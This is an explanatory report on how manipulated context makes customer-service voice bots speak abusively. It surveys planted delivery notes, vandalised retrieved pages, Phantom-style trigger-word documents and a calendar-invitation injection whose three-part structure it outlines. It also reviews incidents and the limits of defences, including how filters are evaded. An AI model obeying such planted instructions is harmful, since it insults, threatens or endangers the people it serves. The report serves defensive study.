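# Context poisoning in customer-facing voice bots: how manipulated text leads to abusive speech, and how to prevent it

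## How a voice bot builds its context and what it means to poison it

A voice bot is software that holds spoken conversations with customers or users on a company's behalf. Such bots answer phones, take restaurant bookings, track orders and reset passwords. Current voice bots are built around a large language model, a program that produces text, or in newer systems sound, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its context, which is all the text or audio it receives when it produces a reply. The operator, the company that deploys the bot, writes only part of this context. The rest comes from callers, documents the bot looks up and notes that software saved during earlier calls.

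Context poisoning means putting text into the context that makes the model behave in ways the operator did not intend. The bot may then insult, threaten or endanger the person on the line. The same weakness can lead to data theft or unauthorised payments. Much of the experimental evidence comes from researchers concerned with those harms, so applying it to abusive speech takes some care.

### Two ways to build the bot

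The older design is a chain in which a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's audio and a language model writes a reply from the transcript and the rest of the context. An output filter may check the reply before a speech synthesiser turns it into sound. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the chain to operators who want to inspect or replace each stage. They can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and produce speech only once an answer is approved.

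Every handoff adds delay, and a transcript loses much of the caller's tone and rhythm. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI gave both as reasons to move away from the chain.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate transcription and voice stages. *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad shift among researchers towards this design, because it cuts delay and keeps more of the voice. All four open models that Kim and colleagues tested still write a text reply alongside the spoken one, because replies generated only as speech have weaker content. When they transcribed the speech and compared it with the model's own text, the word error rate ranged from 5.9 percent for Lyra to 24.9 percent for MiniCPM-o. Some of that gap may come from the transcription software, but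 the caller may still hear something slightly different from the text that a reviewer reads.

GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, sits between the two designs. One model listens and speaks at the same time, and it passes harder reasoning and any use of company systems to a separate text model. The business-review company Yelp already uses it to answer calls for reservations and food orders. Because each model has its own context, hostile text can enter the text model's context and then pass, within an ordinary-looking result, to the model that talks to the caller.

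### One sequence, one token at a time

In all of these designs the model builds its reply out of tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) or short slices of sound. Write c for the context and y for a reply made of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The probability of the whole reply is

p(y | c) = ∏ p(y_t | c, y_<t)

Here y_<t stands for the tokens of the reply that the model has already produced, and ∏ means that the individual tokens' probabilities are multiplied. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the next step then depends on that token too. When the reply ends, it also becomes part of c for the next turn. A turn is one utterance by the caller or one reply by the bot.

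A bot can produce an insult without any part of the system deciding to be rude, as long as the context makes rude tokens likely enough. A hostile opening can then make hostility more likely in the rest of the sentence and the rest of the call. Take a hypothetical phone line that produces 10,000 replies a day. If a clean context yields an abusive reply once in a million, the operator will see one about every hundred days. If poisoning raises the rate to once in a thousand, there will be about ten a day, although 99.9 percent of replies will still look fine.

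The c in the formula is a single sequence. Software joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any stored memories, any retrieved text and the earlier turns end to end, and the model conditions on all of it. A program that queries a database can prevent a related attack, SQL injection, by putting a customer's typed input in a separate slot, whose contents the database engine never runs as a command. A language model has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that inside the model there is no "data" or "instructions", only the next token. He concluded that prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions from text that should have no authority over it, may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

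Model makers wrap each part of the sequence in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or an outside tool, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the model's internal activity preserves these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's tag from that activity. Because the content was the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags.

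Then they ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifiers gave the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked every word as coming from the user. The result depended on how the text sounded, and the tags had little effect.

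Labels and training offer some protection in practice. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary fake commands in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed them at most 2 percent of the time. They attribute this mostly to models recognising familiar attacks, and point out that skilled human testers get past models with near-perfect scores on the standard tests. Their own data fit that explanation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the planted text registered least as a user's words to 70 percent when it registered most. These experiments used text models, so the results apply most directly to the chain design. They do not show whether a speech-to-speech model separates the caller's voice from a retrieved document any better.

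### A parcel company's phone bot

Suppose a parcel company runs a bot on its customer line, and a woman calls to ask where her parcel is. The bot looks up the tracking number and adds the parcel's record to its context, including a free-text delivery note that the sender typed into a web form. This step, called retrieval, also adds a passage from the company's help pages. The context also includes a stored note from a call in the spring, which records that she prefers afternoon deliveries. By the time the model starts to answer, at least four parties, only one of them the company, have written parts of its context.

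| Part of the context | Who can write to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff and contractors | Every call, until staff change it |
| The caller's turns | The caller, and anyone else the phone picks up | The rest of the call, possibly only as a summary |
| The bot's own turns | The model, under the influence of every other row | The rest of the call, possibly only as a summary |
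| Help-page passages | The operator's staff, and anyone able to edit the pages | In the context, one call; on the page, until someone removes them |
| Parcel record and delivery note | The sender, the recipient, couriers and depot staff | Every call about that parcel, until the company deletes the record |
| Long-term memory | Note-taking software, and so indirectly whoever spoke on earlier calls | Every later call from that customer, until someone deletes the note |

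The parcel company is invented, but its limits would resemble those of real products. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, GPT-Live's context holds 128,000 tokens by default, counting sound as well as text, and the operator's starting instructions can take up to 16,384 of them. Once a conversation fills more than 90 percent of the space, the system starts a new voice engine in the background. The new engine receives the original instructions in full but at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of older ones. A hostile remark from the start of a long call may therefore be lost, or it may survive in the summary. Earlier turns can also outlast the call if the operator switches storage on, which lets it keep a recording for 30 days and allow a customer who hung up to resume from the same point.

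A caller's words and the bot's words may not carry equal weight either. When Kim and colleagues tested their four speech models on earlier parts of a conversation, all four recalled their own remarks better than the user's. On a five-point scale, GLM-4-Voice scored 2.76 for its own remarks and 1.94 for the user's. This is probably because the model's side of the conversation exists as both text and sound, while the user's exists only as sound. If larger commercial models share this bias, a nasty sentence spoken by the bot could shape the rest of the call more than one spoken by the caller, though nobody seems to have tested this.

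The delivery note should worry the company most, because a stranger can write it and a customer will hear the result. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested similar voice agents, which they built for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm. The logistics agent tracked shipments, rescheduled deliveries and changed addresses. An automated attacker held conversations of up to ten turns with each agent. One aim was to plant false instructions, such as a fake routing note, in the conversation history or the records and have the agent act on them.

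They tested seven models as the agent's core, and this worked in 4 to 19 percent of attempts when the agent could read the customer database directly. When they restricted the agent to narrow queries, identity fraud and leaks of private data, two of the attacker's other aims, fell to zero for every model. Planted instructions still worked in 7 to 15 percent of attempts, and the rate rose slightly for five of the seven models. That makes sense, since limiting what a bot can fetch doesn't remove a false note that has already reached the context. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, now well behind the best, and the test measured improper compliance, not abuse.

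### Reading aloud, obeying and imitating

If the sender of the parcel has a grudge against the woman waiting for it, he can harass her through the bot in more than one way.

The simplest way to poison the context is to type an insult into the delivery note. When the customer asks whether there are any notes on her parcel, the bot reads the insult aloud. The model is working as intended, because it is designed to read out delivery notes. Supplying the note as background information does not help much. OpenAI warns developers that the assistant may repeat information from any channel they can use to feed a live session, including the one for facts they are not asking it to say.

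He can also address the note to the bot and tell it how to treat anyone who calls about this parcel. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the bot's user hides instructions in material the bot reads. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The delivery note need not contain any rude words, because the model would compose the abuse, so a search for swearing would not find such a note.

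A bot can produce abusive speech by imitation, even without an insult to read out or a command to follow. Models continue text in the style of what came before, so a context full of hostility makes a hostile reply more likely. The sender could fill the record with angry remarks about the recipient, or hostility could build up during the conversation with no outsider involved.

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*. They took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos and fed them to ChatGPT 4.0 one turn at a time. At each step, the model received everything the people had said so far and a request for the most plausible next response. The researchers scored each turn by counting insulting phrases (at double weight), rude words and direct use of "you", and adjusting for length.

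Overall, the model was about half a point milder per turn than the humans. It was sarcastic more often, with implied insults in 27 percent of its turns, compared with 9 percent of the humans' turns. But it grew ruder by roughly one point every 15 turns as the arguments continued, and eventually produced obscene insults and a threat to scratch someone's car.

How far this applies to a customer phone line is debatable. The researchers asked for a plausible line of dialogue in a quarrel between strangers, and such dialogue is rude. A parcel bot has instructions to be courteous in its system prompt, and its makers have trained it to stay calm. The model in the study is also old. But the direction of the effect does carry over. Nobody told the model to become ruder as it went along, and only the context changed from one turn to the next.

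### Who provokes the bot and who suffers

Security guidance usually classifies these attacks by where the text enters. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for instance, calls an injection direct if the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect if the instructions are inside content that the model has to read. For abusive speech, classifying attacks by who hears the abuse is at least as useful.

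The standard case of a customer provoking a bot involves the British parcel company DPD. The Conversation recounts that in January 2024, a customer could not get DPD's text chatbot to help find a missing parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticising the company and to swear, and it did both. The exchange spread widely on social media, and DPD soon disabled the bot. The incident embarrassed the company, but the bot swore only at the customer who had asked it to.

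Such stories also need checking. In April 2026, Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* traced viral posts about customers supposedly talking the McDonald's assistant into writing computer code. A source familiar with the company's internal investigation said that it had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fake. The article does describe real cases of users getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to go off task.

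The woman calling about her parcel did not write the delivery note, cannot see it and has no reason to expect abuse. She is the victim of a third party, so the usual defence of a misbehaving chatbot, that the user provoked it, does not apply.

Many callers fall between the two. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which 17 percent admitted to swearing to get past an automated agent. The poll's sponsor, Parloa, sells such agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate the hostility. These callers put hostile language into the context without meaning to manipulate anything. If a bot responded to one of them with abuse, it would be hard to argue that the caller had sought it.

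### Two incidents that were not poisoning

Odd or offensive speech from a company's assistant does not prove that someone poisoned its context. Two events from 2026 that at first looked like AI misbehaviour had other causes.

In February, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about its phone assistant, Olive. When one gave a date of birth, the bot rambled about its mother, who was supposedly born in the same year. Another said it kept claiming to be a real person. Woolworths told AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that a staff member had written the birthday responses several years earlier to make Olive more personable, and that the company had now removed them. The Conversation suggests that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a matching line from an old decision tree. The script was bad, but it was the operator's own and worked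 roughly as its writer intended, and nobody had slipped anything into the context.

The second event involved Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that can phone businesses on its user's behalf. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters in September that a Meta employee had asked Muse to call an internet and cable provider and negotiate a bill. The transcript contained a racist reference made by a human contractor. No model was on the call, so context poisoning could not have caused the remark. Meta had been quietly routing some employees' calls to people, partly because internal tests suggested that humans could complete 95 to 98 percent of them, more than the AI could. A vice president apologised, said the company had rolled the feature back for now, and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta projects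 again.

In both cases, the listener could not have worked out the cause from the call alone. Explaining Olive's behaviour took a statement from Woolworths, and explaining the remark on the Muse call took Meta's internal posts. This makes it harder to judge how common poisoning is. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a company's phone line so that it abused other customers. That is mildly reassuring, but a customer who got such a call would probably blame a glitch, and only the operator could read the logs containing the evidence.

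The closest thing to a public test on a live service came in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, the security firm Codewall used an AI agent to attack Jack & Jill, a London recruiting platform with voice bots for candidates and employers. The agent found that the voice system gave its connection credentials to anyone, and used them to talk to the candidates' bot for 28 rounds, moving from harmless questions to attempts to break its rules. The bot kept to its rules, although it addressed the agent as "Mr. President" when the agent posed as Donald Trump. This account comes from Codewall and has not been independently confirmed. The agent also attacked only its own conversation, so even if it had made the bot swear, this would have been provocation, as in the DPD case, and no other customer would have heard it.

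## Retrieved documents: Alexa's vandalised encyclopedia entry and a planted-document experiment

The delivery note in the parcel example reaches the bot because it is part of the caller's record. Many bots also search large collections of text, some of which strangers can edit. The best-known case of harm from such edits involved Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and happened before companies put large language models behind their phone lines.

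### A question about the heart

Danni Morritt, a 29-year-old British student paramedic, asked her Echo speaker about the cardiac cycle, the sequence of events in a heartbeat. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Echo goes off-script and instructs user to commit suicide* reports that Alexa began with a routine explanation, then said that human beings are bad for the planet and told her to stab herself in the heart for the greater good. Alexa gave Wikipedia as its source and repeated the passage when her husband came to listen.

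British tabloids picked up the story in December 2019, and The Washington Times (2019) then checked the public revision history of Wikipedia's "cardiac cycle" entry. In June of that year, someone using an internet address in India had edited the page several times and added the same words, which stayed up for only a few hours. Amazon told the newspaper that it had investigated and fixed the error, but gave no further explanation.

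If Morritt asked her question shortly before the tabloids reported it, Alexa recited a passage that had been gone from Wikipedia for about six months. Amazon probably held its own copy of the entry, made during the few hours the passage was online, and had not refreshed it since. Amazon has not confirmed this. An operator that removes a hostile passage from a page also has to remove it from every copy its bot can search.

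In December 2021, a 10-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*. Her mother shouted "No, Alexa, no!", and the girl was not hurt. Amazon again said it had fixed the error as soon as it knew about it.

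Nothing suggests that anyone planted this answer. The stunt had been circulating on TikTok for about a year, and Rumpf's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* reports that Alexa introduced it as something it had found on the web. The page may have been a warning against the stunt. Alexa later made that kind of mistake. In Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), testers heard it present several false claims as true and credit them to the fact-checkers who had debunked them. Amazon said its automated systems pull the most relevant information from many sources and had taken these claims out of context.

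Amazon had already had trouble with text from Reddit. From 2016 it ran an annual contest in which university teams built chatbots that customers could talk to through Alexa. Most of the bots searched the internet for something to say, including popular social media posts that seemed relevant to the user's last remark. Reuters' *'Kill your foster parents'* (2018) reports that a bot said the words in its title to a customer in 2017, and that an internal investigation found the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. Another bot, from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, turned nasty because its team had trained it on Reddit comments. Its hostility was in the model itself and would have remained whatever the bot looked up.

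Amazon told Vice News, as cited by IFLScience, that a contest bot might accidentally pick up something inappropriate from the internet. Android Authority reported that Amazon also called such cases "quite rare". They may well have been, but the three 2018 finalists held 1.7 million conversations between August and November, so even a rate of one in 100,000 would have meant 17 such cases.

The problem has continued since the contest. The OECD's *Reddit AI Chatbot Recommends Dangerous Drug Use* (2025), an incident record with a machine-written summary, describes how Reddit's text-based answer bot suggested heroin and kratom for pain.

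### Why a reciting system is so easy to mislead

Alexa answered Morritt by selecting a passage and reading it aloud. In a system like that, whoever writes the passage determines what the bot says. The vandal did not need to give Alexa an instruction or even know it existed, and Alexa had no model trained to refuse.

A language model composes its own reply, so it may leave an insult out or report it with disapproval, but it may also obey an instruction in the passage. Once a hostile passage is in the collection, the chance that a given question leads to abuse is

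P(abuse) = P(retrieved) × P(abusive reply | retrieved)

The first factor depends on the search. The second is close to 1 for a system that only recites, but for a language model it depends on the model's training and the passage's content.

### How similarity search chooses passages

Most current systems search by meaning. Software cuts the documents into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. The same model turns the caller's question into a vector. The system then scores each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

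sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The k highest-scoring passages go into the context, and k is often 5.

Suppose the parcel company's collection has four passages and k = 2. Each vector in this example has three numbers, for how much the text concerns late parcels, refunds and anything else. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. A caller asks whether she can have her money back because her parcel is late, and her question becomes the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so each score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The table shows two versions of the hostile passage, but the collection contains only one of them at a time.

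| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of delay | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| How to claim a refund | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Depot opening hours | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |
| Hostile passage: insults only | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |
| Hostile passage: insults mixed with remarks about late parcels and refunds | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.77 |

If the hostile passage contains only insults, the search returns the two useful passages. If the hostile passage also discusses late parcels and refunds, it ranks second and displaces the refund instructions, so the model receives the insults and loses half of the useful information. Raising k to 3 would restore the refund instructions but would not remove the insults. The score measures topic, regardless of who wrote a passage, whether it is true or whether it is abusive.

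In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this contest protects a real collection. They used 11 standard collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents and added one hostile text for each question they tested. The text was a general command unrelated to the question, and on its own it never reached the top five results. When they added a short opening that an algorithm had tuned to the question, it reached the top five almost every time in most collections. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer. The attacker still needs to guess well which embedding model the system uses, because an opening tuned on one small open model worked only 10 percent of the time against OpenAI's.

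So a collection with plenty of relevant material gives some protection against a casual troublemaker. It would not have protected Morritt, because the vandal wrote about heartbeats inside an article that was already the natural one to retrieve for her question. It also doesn't protect the woman waiting for her parcel, because the bot fetches the delivery note by tracking number and no other document could be retrieved in its place.

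### Phantom: one document and a chosen word

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct experiment on abuse through a planted document, though it is now more than two years old. It assumes an attacker who can place a single document where a bot will search, for instance by emailing a file to someone whose assistant reads the files on their computer. The attacker chooses an ordinary word, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. One part of the document makes it closely match any question containing that word and poorly match other questions. The rest gives the model a command and helps overcome its training to refuse.

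Users who never mention the word get normal answers, so an operator who checks the bot with a few dozen routine questions would probably find nothing wrong.

The researchers tried to make the model do one of five things: refuse to answer, express a biased opinion, insult or threaten its user, reveal the retrieved passages, or misuse an email tool. Their main collection was MS MARCO, which has more than 8 million passages and about a million real search questions. They also reported results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The system retrieved five passages per question. They ran each test three times, using 25 questions that contained the chosen word.

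The abuse tests used the word "BMW". Vicuna-7B, a small open model, insulted the user in 52 percent of cases, and Llama3-8B, another small open model, produced death threats in 28 percent. The search returned the planted document for all but 2.7 percent of the questions, so nearly all failed attacks were cases where the model received the document but did not produce the abuse. The researchers judged the replies by hand because the insults and threats varied so much in style.

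Biasing a model's opinion was much easier than making it insult or threaten the user. Across four models and three chosen words, between 80 and 96 percent of the replies attacked the brand or person as instructed. Two of the models did so after only a plain command in the document. Plain commands to insult or threaten the user never worked, and the researchers had to add far more specially optimised text to get that result.

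The researchers attribute the difference to what the document has to overcome. In each case it has to draw the model away from answering the question. A harsh opinion about a brand is still a kind of answer, and the models' training discouraged it only inconsistently. Insults and threats against the user are among the outputs that safety training most strongly discourages. The researchers also found threats harder to obtain than insults, which seems plausible, but the published rates don't show how much harder because they tested each aim on a different model.

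These models were small even in 2024, and the strongest version of the attack required access to their internals. On models they could not inspect, the researchers used documents to try to make the model refuse to answer. This worked 51 to 68 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 to 25 percent on GPT-4. They also made a real product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, disparage the Xbox and reveal stored emails. They did not report trying to get abuse from the GPT models or Chat with RTX.

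Still, 28 percent of questions containing a particular word could be a lot of questions on a BMW dealer's phone line, where most callers would say it.

### Harmful content without a command

Unlike Phantom's documents, the vandalised Wikipedia entry contained no instruction to be abusive, only text to read out. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gives some idea of how language models handle harmful material that comes without instructions. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions, on subjects including self-harm, hate and explosives, all with answers somewhere on Wikipedia. The models gave the harmful answer 6 to 26 percent of the time without any documents, and 41 to 91 percent of the time with the relevant page in the context.

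Part of the rise occurred because the models now had information they had lacked, but their training to refuse did not stop them from passing it on. The users in this test had asked for something harmful, so the test doesn't show what would happen to an innocent caller. It most resembles the live-plug case, in which a child asked for a challenge and the system gave one.

An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), found that even harmless documents can make a model less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without documents and 7.9 percent of the time with safe documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw this effect in only some models. When their documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three of the five models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. A model that behaves well without retrieval may behave worse with it, so operators should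 test the model with retrieval switched on.

### Planted documents and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Phantom's insult test on a current model. Recent experiments mostly test how easily a planted document can make a model give a wrong answer, not whether it can make the model abuse its user.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single document of at most 100 words. They tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three collections, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without the document. The most effective of five styles of planted text succeeded 41 to 67 percent of the time against GPT-4o, depending on the collection. It succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 and 69 to 91 percent against GPT-5.5, so newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 was most vulnerable to a blunt instruction to give the wrong answer,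 and GPT-5.5 to text that presented the wrong answer as a recent correction. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

The team then tried five published defences on six of the models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across all five styles and three collections.

| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40–99% | 37–90% |
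| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 34–99% | 32–92% |
| TrustRAG | Groups the retrieved passages and drops suspicious ones | 32–87% | 31–82% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to read the passages sceptically | 13–37% | 15–45% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote | 8–37% | 4–29% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model check the passages against its own knowledge | 4–12% | 31–77% |

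Rewording the question hardly helps, because the planted document is still about the right subject. The biggest reductions come from defences that act after the search, while the model generates its answer, but these may not suit a customer line. AstuteRAG can work for trivia because a strong model can answer without the retrieved documents, but no model has information about a particular parcel until it reads the record. RobustRAG's vote should make it hard for an insult in one hostile passage to reach the reply, but this requires other passages on the same subject, and a parcel has only one delivery note.

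Sceptical instructions are the easiest of these defences to add, but the evidence on them conflicts. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) instructed Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and it accepted the planted answer more often, with the rate on HotpotQA rising from 35 to 61 percent. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, InstructRAG made a large difference to GPT-5.2 but a much smaller one to a Llama model of about the same size as Dahal and Xiong's. The wording of the instruction probably matters as well as the strength of the model. Operators who add such an instruction to the system prompt should measure its effect before relying on it.

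### Filtering passages before the model reads them

Another approach removes the planted document after the search, before it reaches the model. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this against Phantom's own method, using an attack that had "iPhone" as the chosen word and aimed to make the model refuse to answer. Their filter finds the words that contribute most to the match between question and passage. It hides each of them and uses a small language model to estimate how likely the original word was in that position. Words that an attacker added to make the search select the passage tend to look out of place, so the small model gives them very low probabilities, and the filter drops passages whose scores are too low.

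The new filter removed every Phantom document in all three collections, and the attack's success rate fell from between 24 and 60 percent to 0.5 percent or less. A simpler filter, which measures how unlikely the whole passage is, also caught every Phantom document. But against an attack that produces more fluent text, the simpler filter caught only 21 to 62 percent of the documents, while the new one still caught them all.

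The new filter also threw out some useful passages. On MS MARCO, a standard score for how well the search ranks relevant documents fell by a third, from 0.171 to 0.114, and the share of correct answers without an attack fell from 40.5 to 34.5 percent. The losses on the other two collections were smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may miss naturally written text, which they did not test. The Wikipedia vandal wrote text of this kind, and someone sending a parcel with a grudge would do the same.

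Other filters may have done well because of how researchers build the tests. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations and found that in at least eight, the planted passages contained the target question word for word, because a widely used attack program puts it there. Someone vandalising a help page wouldn't know exactly what a caller would ask. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still returned 93 percent of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19 to 76 percent.

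They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations included no false-alarm rate for the filter as an operator would run it. In their own tests, TrustRAG's filtering stage discarded 24 percent of harmless documents. A phone bot that loses a quarter of its help pages will give many poor answers even when nobody is attacking it.

### What counts as a successful attack

Many of these experiments, including the one on GPT-5.5, count an attack as successful if the planted answer appears anywhere in the reply. Dahal and Xiong show how much this can distort the results. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, the planted answer appeared in 60 replies whether or not the TrustRAG defence was used. A second model judged that 35 replies endorsed the planted answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it. In many of the defended replies, the model had mentioned the planted answer to question or reject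 it.

The judge's count is the better measure for factual questions, but the cruder count may be more relevant for abuse. If a bot tells a customer that the note on her parcel calls her a thief, she has still heard the insult, even if the bot adds that it disagrees. A defence that teaches the model to discuss suspicious text openly could make such replies more common.

The usual scoring counts a refusal as resisting the attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can therefore bring the attack success rate near zero by refusing most questions. None of the papers it reviewed reported what share of replies were refusals. An operator comparing defences should ask for that figure, because a phone bot that keeps refusing to answer is useless to callers even if it is safe.

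### Controlling what enters the collection

Since filters miss so much, it makes sense to limit who can write to the collection. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest strict access control, integrity checks on documents and records of where each one came from. They warn that these rules also shrink the collection and make the bot less useful. That loss should be acceptable for a parcel company whose own staff write its help pages, but it is much more serious for a general assistant that has to answer questions on subjects such as the heart.

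A waiting period is an easier option for public sources. The hostile passage stayed on Wikipedia for only hours, so a system that copied only text at least a day or two old would probably never have picked it up. Regularly refreshing the stored copy would have removed the passage long before December. Neither measure helps with delivery notes, emails or calendar invitations, which have to reach the bot soon after the sender writes them.

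## A calendar invitation that made Google's assistant read out abuse

Anyone with a person's email address can send them a calendar invitation, and a voice assistant may read out the invitation's title when the user asks about upcoming events. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, used such a title to make Google's assistant abuse its user. Their experiment is probably the closest published match to the parcel company's delivery note, because an outsider wrote the text, a commercial product read it aloud, and the user had only asked an ordinary question.

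The researchers attacked three products built on Gemini, Google's family of language models: the Gemini website, the Gemini phone app and the voice assistant Google Assistant. They describe 14 attacks, most of which they carried out. In some, an invitation opened the windows of a flat, switched on its boiler or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

### What the invitation did

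The researchers sent the invitation to one of their own accounts. When the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, it fetched the calendar entries, which brought the invitation's title into its context. The assistant then said that the user's medical tests had found a disease. It said that it and the user's family hated the user, and that the world would be better if the user committed suicide. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that the assistant displayed the words on the screen as well as speaking them.

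The invitation's title had three parts. The first was a false marker that imitated how software might signal the end of the calendar data, so that the rest would not look like part of an event. The second was an instruction to replace the assistant's usual opening line with the abusive passage, which the title supplied in full. The third was a delayed trigger, a condition on what the user said next, which the researchers made so broad that almost any English sentence would meet it.

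The false marker relies on the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. When an event title sounds like an instruction from the system or the user, the model can give it some of the authority of a real one.

All of this was in plain English, and the researchers needed no special hardware or access to the model's internals. In the Phantom experiment, by contrast, planted documents with plain commands to insult the user never worked. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but Gemini's task may also have been easier. It only had to replace one sentence with another that was already in its context, rather than compose the abuse itself. Because the abuse was already written in the event's title, a search for abusive language in the calendar would have caught it.

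The researchers filmed their demonstrations but did not report how often each attack worked. They name Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro as examples of the models the assistants used at the time. Both are now several generations old.

### Why separate agents did not prevent it

Google had already divided the assistant into components, partly to contain attacks like this. A coordinating model talks to the user and plans the work. It passes tasks to agents, which are smaller units with their own tools, such as a calendar agent, an email agent and a smart-home agent. Only the coordinating model can start an agent. Each agent has a private context and sends back only its output.

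When a user asks about meetings, that output is a list of events with their titles. The calendar agent worked as intended and passed the hostile title to the coordinating model, which also speaks to the user. Keeping the agent's context private didn't help, because the hostile text was in the output the agent was supposed to share. GPT-Live-1 has a similar vulnerability wherever its text model passes a result to its voice model.

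The separation did make other attacks harder. Text from the calendar could not immediately start the smart-home agent, so the researchers used a delay that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated earlier. The planted instruction took effect only when the user said something like "thanks", and the coordinating model then started the smart-home agent as if the user had asked for it. Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, adds that the instruction was hidden behind a "show more" button.

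Nassi and colleagues still recommend keeping agents' contexts separate, but they do not list this separation among the measures that would stop abusive speech. A company that splits its phone bot into several agents should not expect that alone to protect callers from a hostile delivery note.

### Scoring the risk

To compare the attacks, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They combined a likelihood score with an impact score. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The last column of the table shows their scores for an assistant with defences they propose.

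| Factor | What the original attack requires | Score | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | The computing skills of a graduate | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | None in particular; it works at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | A routine question | 2 | 2 |
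| Average | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

For the original attack, the calculation is

likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Two of the scores are arguably too low. The researchers told Wired that almost anyone could write such a prompt, which would justify a 3 for expertise. Knowledge also scores a 3 on this scale when the necessary information is on the internet, as many people's email addresses are. Raising both scores to 3 would bring the average to 2.83, which is still "very likely".

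The label is a little misleading, though. The six factors measure only how easy an attack is, so an attack that almost never happens because few people want to carry it out can still be rated "very likely".

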